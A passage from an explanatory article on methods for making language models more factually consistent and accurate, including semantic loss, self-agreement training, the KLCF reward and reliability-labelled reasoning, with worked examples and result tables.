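With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the semantic loss is 0.45. Unlike the simple penalty, it can also penalise a model whose probabilities satisfy the rule. A model that gives both statements a probability of 0.5 is consistent, but its semantic loss is 0.29, because the loss treats the statements as independent and so gives a 0.25 probability that Rex is a poodle but not a dog. The loss reaches zero only if p(A) is 0 or p(B) is 1, so training on it can push intermediate probabilities towards certainty without any new evidence.

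When a rule requires exactly one of several outputs to be true, the 2017 paper describes the loss as capturing how close a prediction comes to satisfying the rule "regardless of which output is correct".

Computing the loss exactly for a language model is usually impossible, because it would require adding up the probabilities of all the texts that obey a rule. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) instead applies the rule to an approximate distribution centred on one sampled output. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) and Calanzone, Teso and Vergari's *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* focus on logical consistency in language models. Any such method needs a list of which statements imply or exclude others, and that list could never be complete for general knowledge.

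Greater consistency doesn't always mean greater accuracy. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tested the semantic loss on sudoku and other tasks that don't involve factual questions, using logical rules written by language models. Without the rules, the networks' outputs were less than 70% consistent on seven of 18 tasks. Even when the rules were correct, the loss raised accuracy (measured by F1, on a scale from 0 to 1) by an average of no more than 0.02. The largest gains, 0.11 to 0.15, were on sudoku. A proper sudoku has only one solution that fits the rules and the given digits, so a fully consistent answer is also the correct one. Rules about birthdays leave almost every date possible, so a consistent answer can still be wrong.

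### When consistent beliefs are false

Suppose a model gives each of these statements a probability of 95%:

- Sydney is the capital of Australia.
- The capital of Australia is on the coast.
- Australia's parliament meets in Sydney.
- Canberra is not the capital of Australia.

All four are false, but they don't contradict each other, so the simple penalty is zero. Correcting only one would increase the penalty. If the model lowered the probability of the last statement to 5%, its answers would break the rule that Canberra is not the capital if Sydney is, and the penalty would be 0.9. Further training might then correct the statement about Sydney or restore the error about Canberra.

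Consistency is more useful when a model's errors are independent. Suppose a model answers two versions of a yes-or-no question, is right 80% of the time on each, and makes its errors independently. Both answers will be right 64% of the time, both will be wrong 4% of the time, and they will disagree the other 32% of the time. If a program keeps only the answers that agree, 94% of them will be right. But if the model always makes the same error on both versions, its answers will always agree and only 80% will be right.

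Training a model to agree with its own most common answer has the same limitation. If three independent answers are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. This training therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to answer, including misconceptions learned from its training text.

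### Agreement with what the model already knows

A model often makes false statements when it could have kept to facts it learned in pretraining. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KLCF, a method for bringing a model's answers closer to that knowledge. Before reinforcement learning, the base model answers each question eight times. A program splits the answers into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become a checklist for that question. The researchers also train a small model on supported and refuted claims to estimate, without searching, whether a new claim is true.

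The main part of the reward, with the weights that worked best, is

¼ × recall + ¼ × precision + ½ × average truth score

Suppose the checklist has ten facts, and an answer states six of them correctly, contradicts one and leaves out three. Recall is 6/10, and precision is 6/7 because it excludes the missing facts. If the small model gives the answer's claims an average truth score of 0.8, this part of the reward is 0.76. Smaller terms cover format, length and general quality.

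Li, Wang and colleagues compared several rewards on Qwen2.5-14B. Besides FActScore's biographies, they used LongFact, which asks for long answers on many subjects.

| Reward | FActScore | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 61.4% | 68.5% | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 72.9% | 67.2% | 95.0% |
| Truth score only | 69.6% | 63.3% | 79.3% | 36.8% |
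| KLCF (both) | 61.2% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 94.6% |
| The model's own estimate that its claims are true | 52.0% | 23.2% | 71.8% | 8.6% |

The method in the last row comes closest to pure self-agreement. It made the answers somewhat more precise, but they left out most of what the original model would have included. KLCF did much better, partly because it used an outside source, Wikipedia, to decide which claims went on the checklist and which ones the small model learned to reject. The researchers acknowledge that training could otherwise reinforce errors in the base model's knowledge. They also chose not to teach the model new facts, so the method can't fill gaps in its knowledge.

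The main practical advantage is speed. After about 20 hours of preparation, scoring an answer takes 2.0 seconds and requires no searches, compared with 10.9 seconds for VeriScore in the same test.

A developer could also try to compute a reward from a model's internal activations, as Nguyen and colleagues' classifier used them to decide when a model should answer. This might come closer to measuring honesty than comparing texts does. But if the model has learned a falsehood, its activations could represent the falsehood as true, and training might change the activations without making the answers more accurate.

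### Marking which thoughts are reliable

*Only Say What You Know* promotes calibration-aware generation, which lets the model consider doubtful claims while it reasons but trains it to leave them out of the answer. To prepare the training data, VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step against web search results. A step gets the label "reliable" if the share of supported claims reaches a set threshold, and "unreliable" otherwise. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften whatever depends on unreliable steps, without adding anything new. The model learns to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer by itself.

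In a sample of 1,000 answers, rewriting by GPT-5 raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%. Training on the rewritten data raised Llama-3.1-8B's combined score for precision and recall from 61.5 to 71.8, averaged over five question sets. Training with either of the two reinforcement learning rewards in the same comparison gave a score of about 68. Answers from the Qwen3 models became 56% to 63% shorter, but their reasoning shrank by only 3% to 13%.

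The labels affect what the model writes. When the researchers changed "unreliable" to "reliable" on some steps, the answers got longer, and the reverse change made them shorter. But much of the improvement came from imitating the filtered answers. On biographies, the Llama model's score rose from 48.2 to 55.7 without any labels in its reasoning, and to 61.1 with them.

As in KLCF, reliability during training was judged against outside evidence. But the finished model answers questions without a checker, so its reliability labels are only its own predictions. *Only Say What You Know* reports that these predictions matched the facts better than the original models' predictions, but a model can still mark a false step as reliable. VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so any systematic errors it makes could have raised the results.

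### How the checks compare with a chess mask

| Check | Cost | What passing guarantees | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask on chess moves | Very low | The move is legal | A losing move |
| Mask on quotations | Very low | The quoted words are in the source | A false claim with an irrelevant or misleading quotation |
| Judge of grounding | At least one model call per answer | Nothing for certain, but the source probably supports the claims | A claim copied from an outdated or mistaken source |
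| Logical consistency | Low for a short list of rules, impractical for all knowledge | With zero penalty, no violation of the listed rules | A consistent set of false beliefs |
| Agreement with the model's own knowledge | Low once preparation is complete | Nothing for certain, but the model would probably make the claim again | A misconception the model has learned |

The mask on quotations takes as little computation as the chess mask and is just as complete, but exact quotation is further from what most readers want. How much further depends on the task. Someone who asks for the exact wording of a contract clause wants little more than an accurate quotation, while someone who asks whether the clause is enforceable also needs the relevant law and an argument that applies it to the clause.

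Grounding and consistency checks can catch each other's errors. A consistency check could reject "Red Bull gives you wings" if the model also holds that no drink makes people grow wings. An up-to-date encyclopedia would expose the false beliefs about Sydney. Using both gives more protection than either alone, unless the source contains the same misconception the model learned in training. This could easily happen, since models and search engines draw on many of the same web pages.
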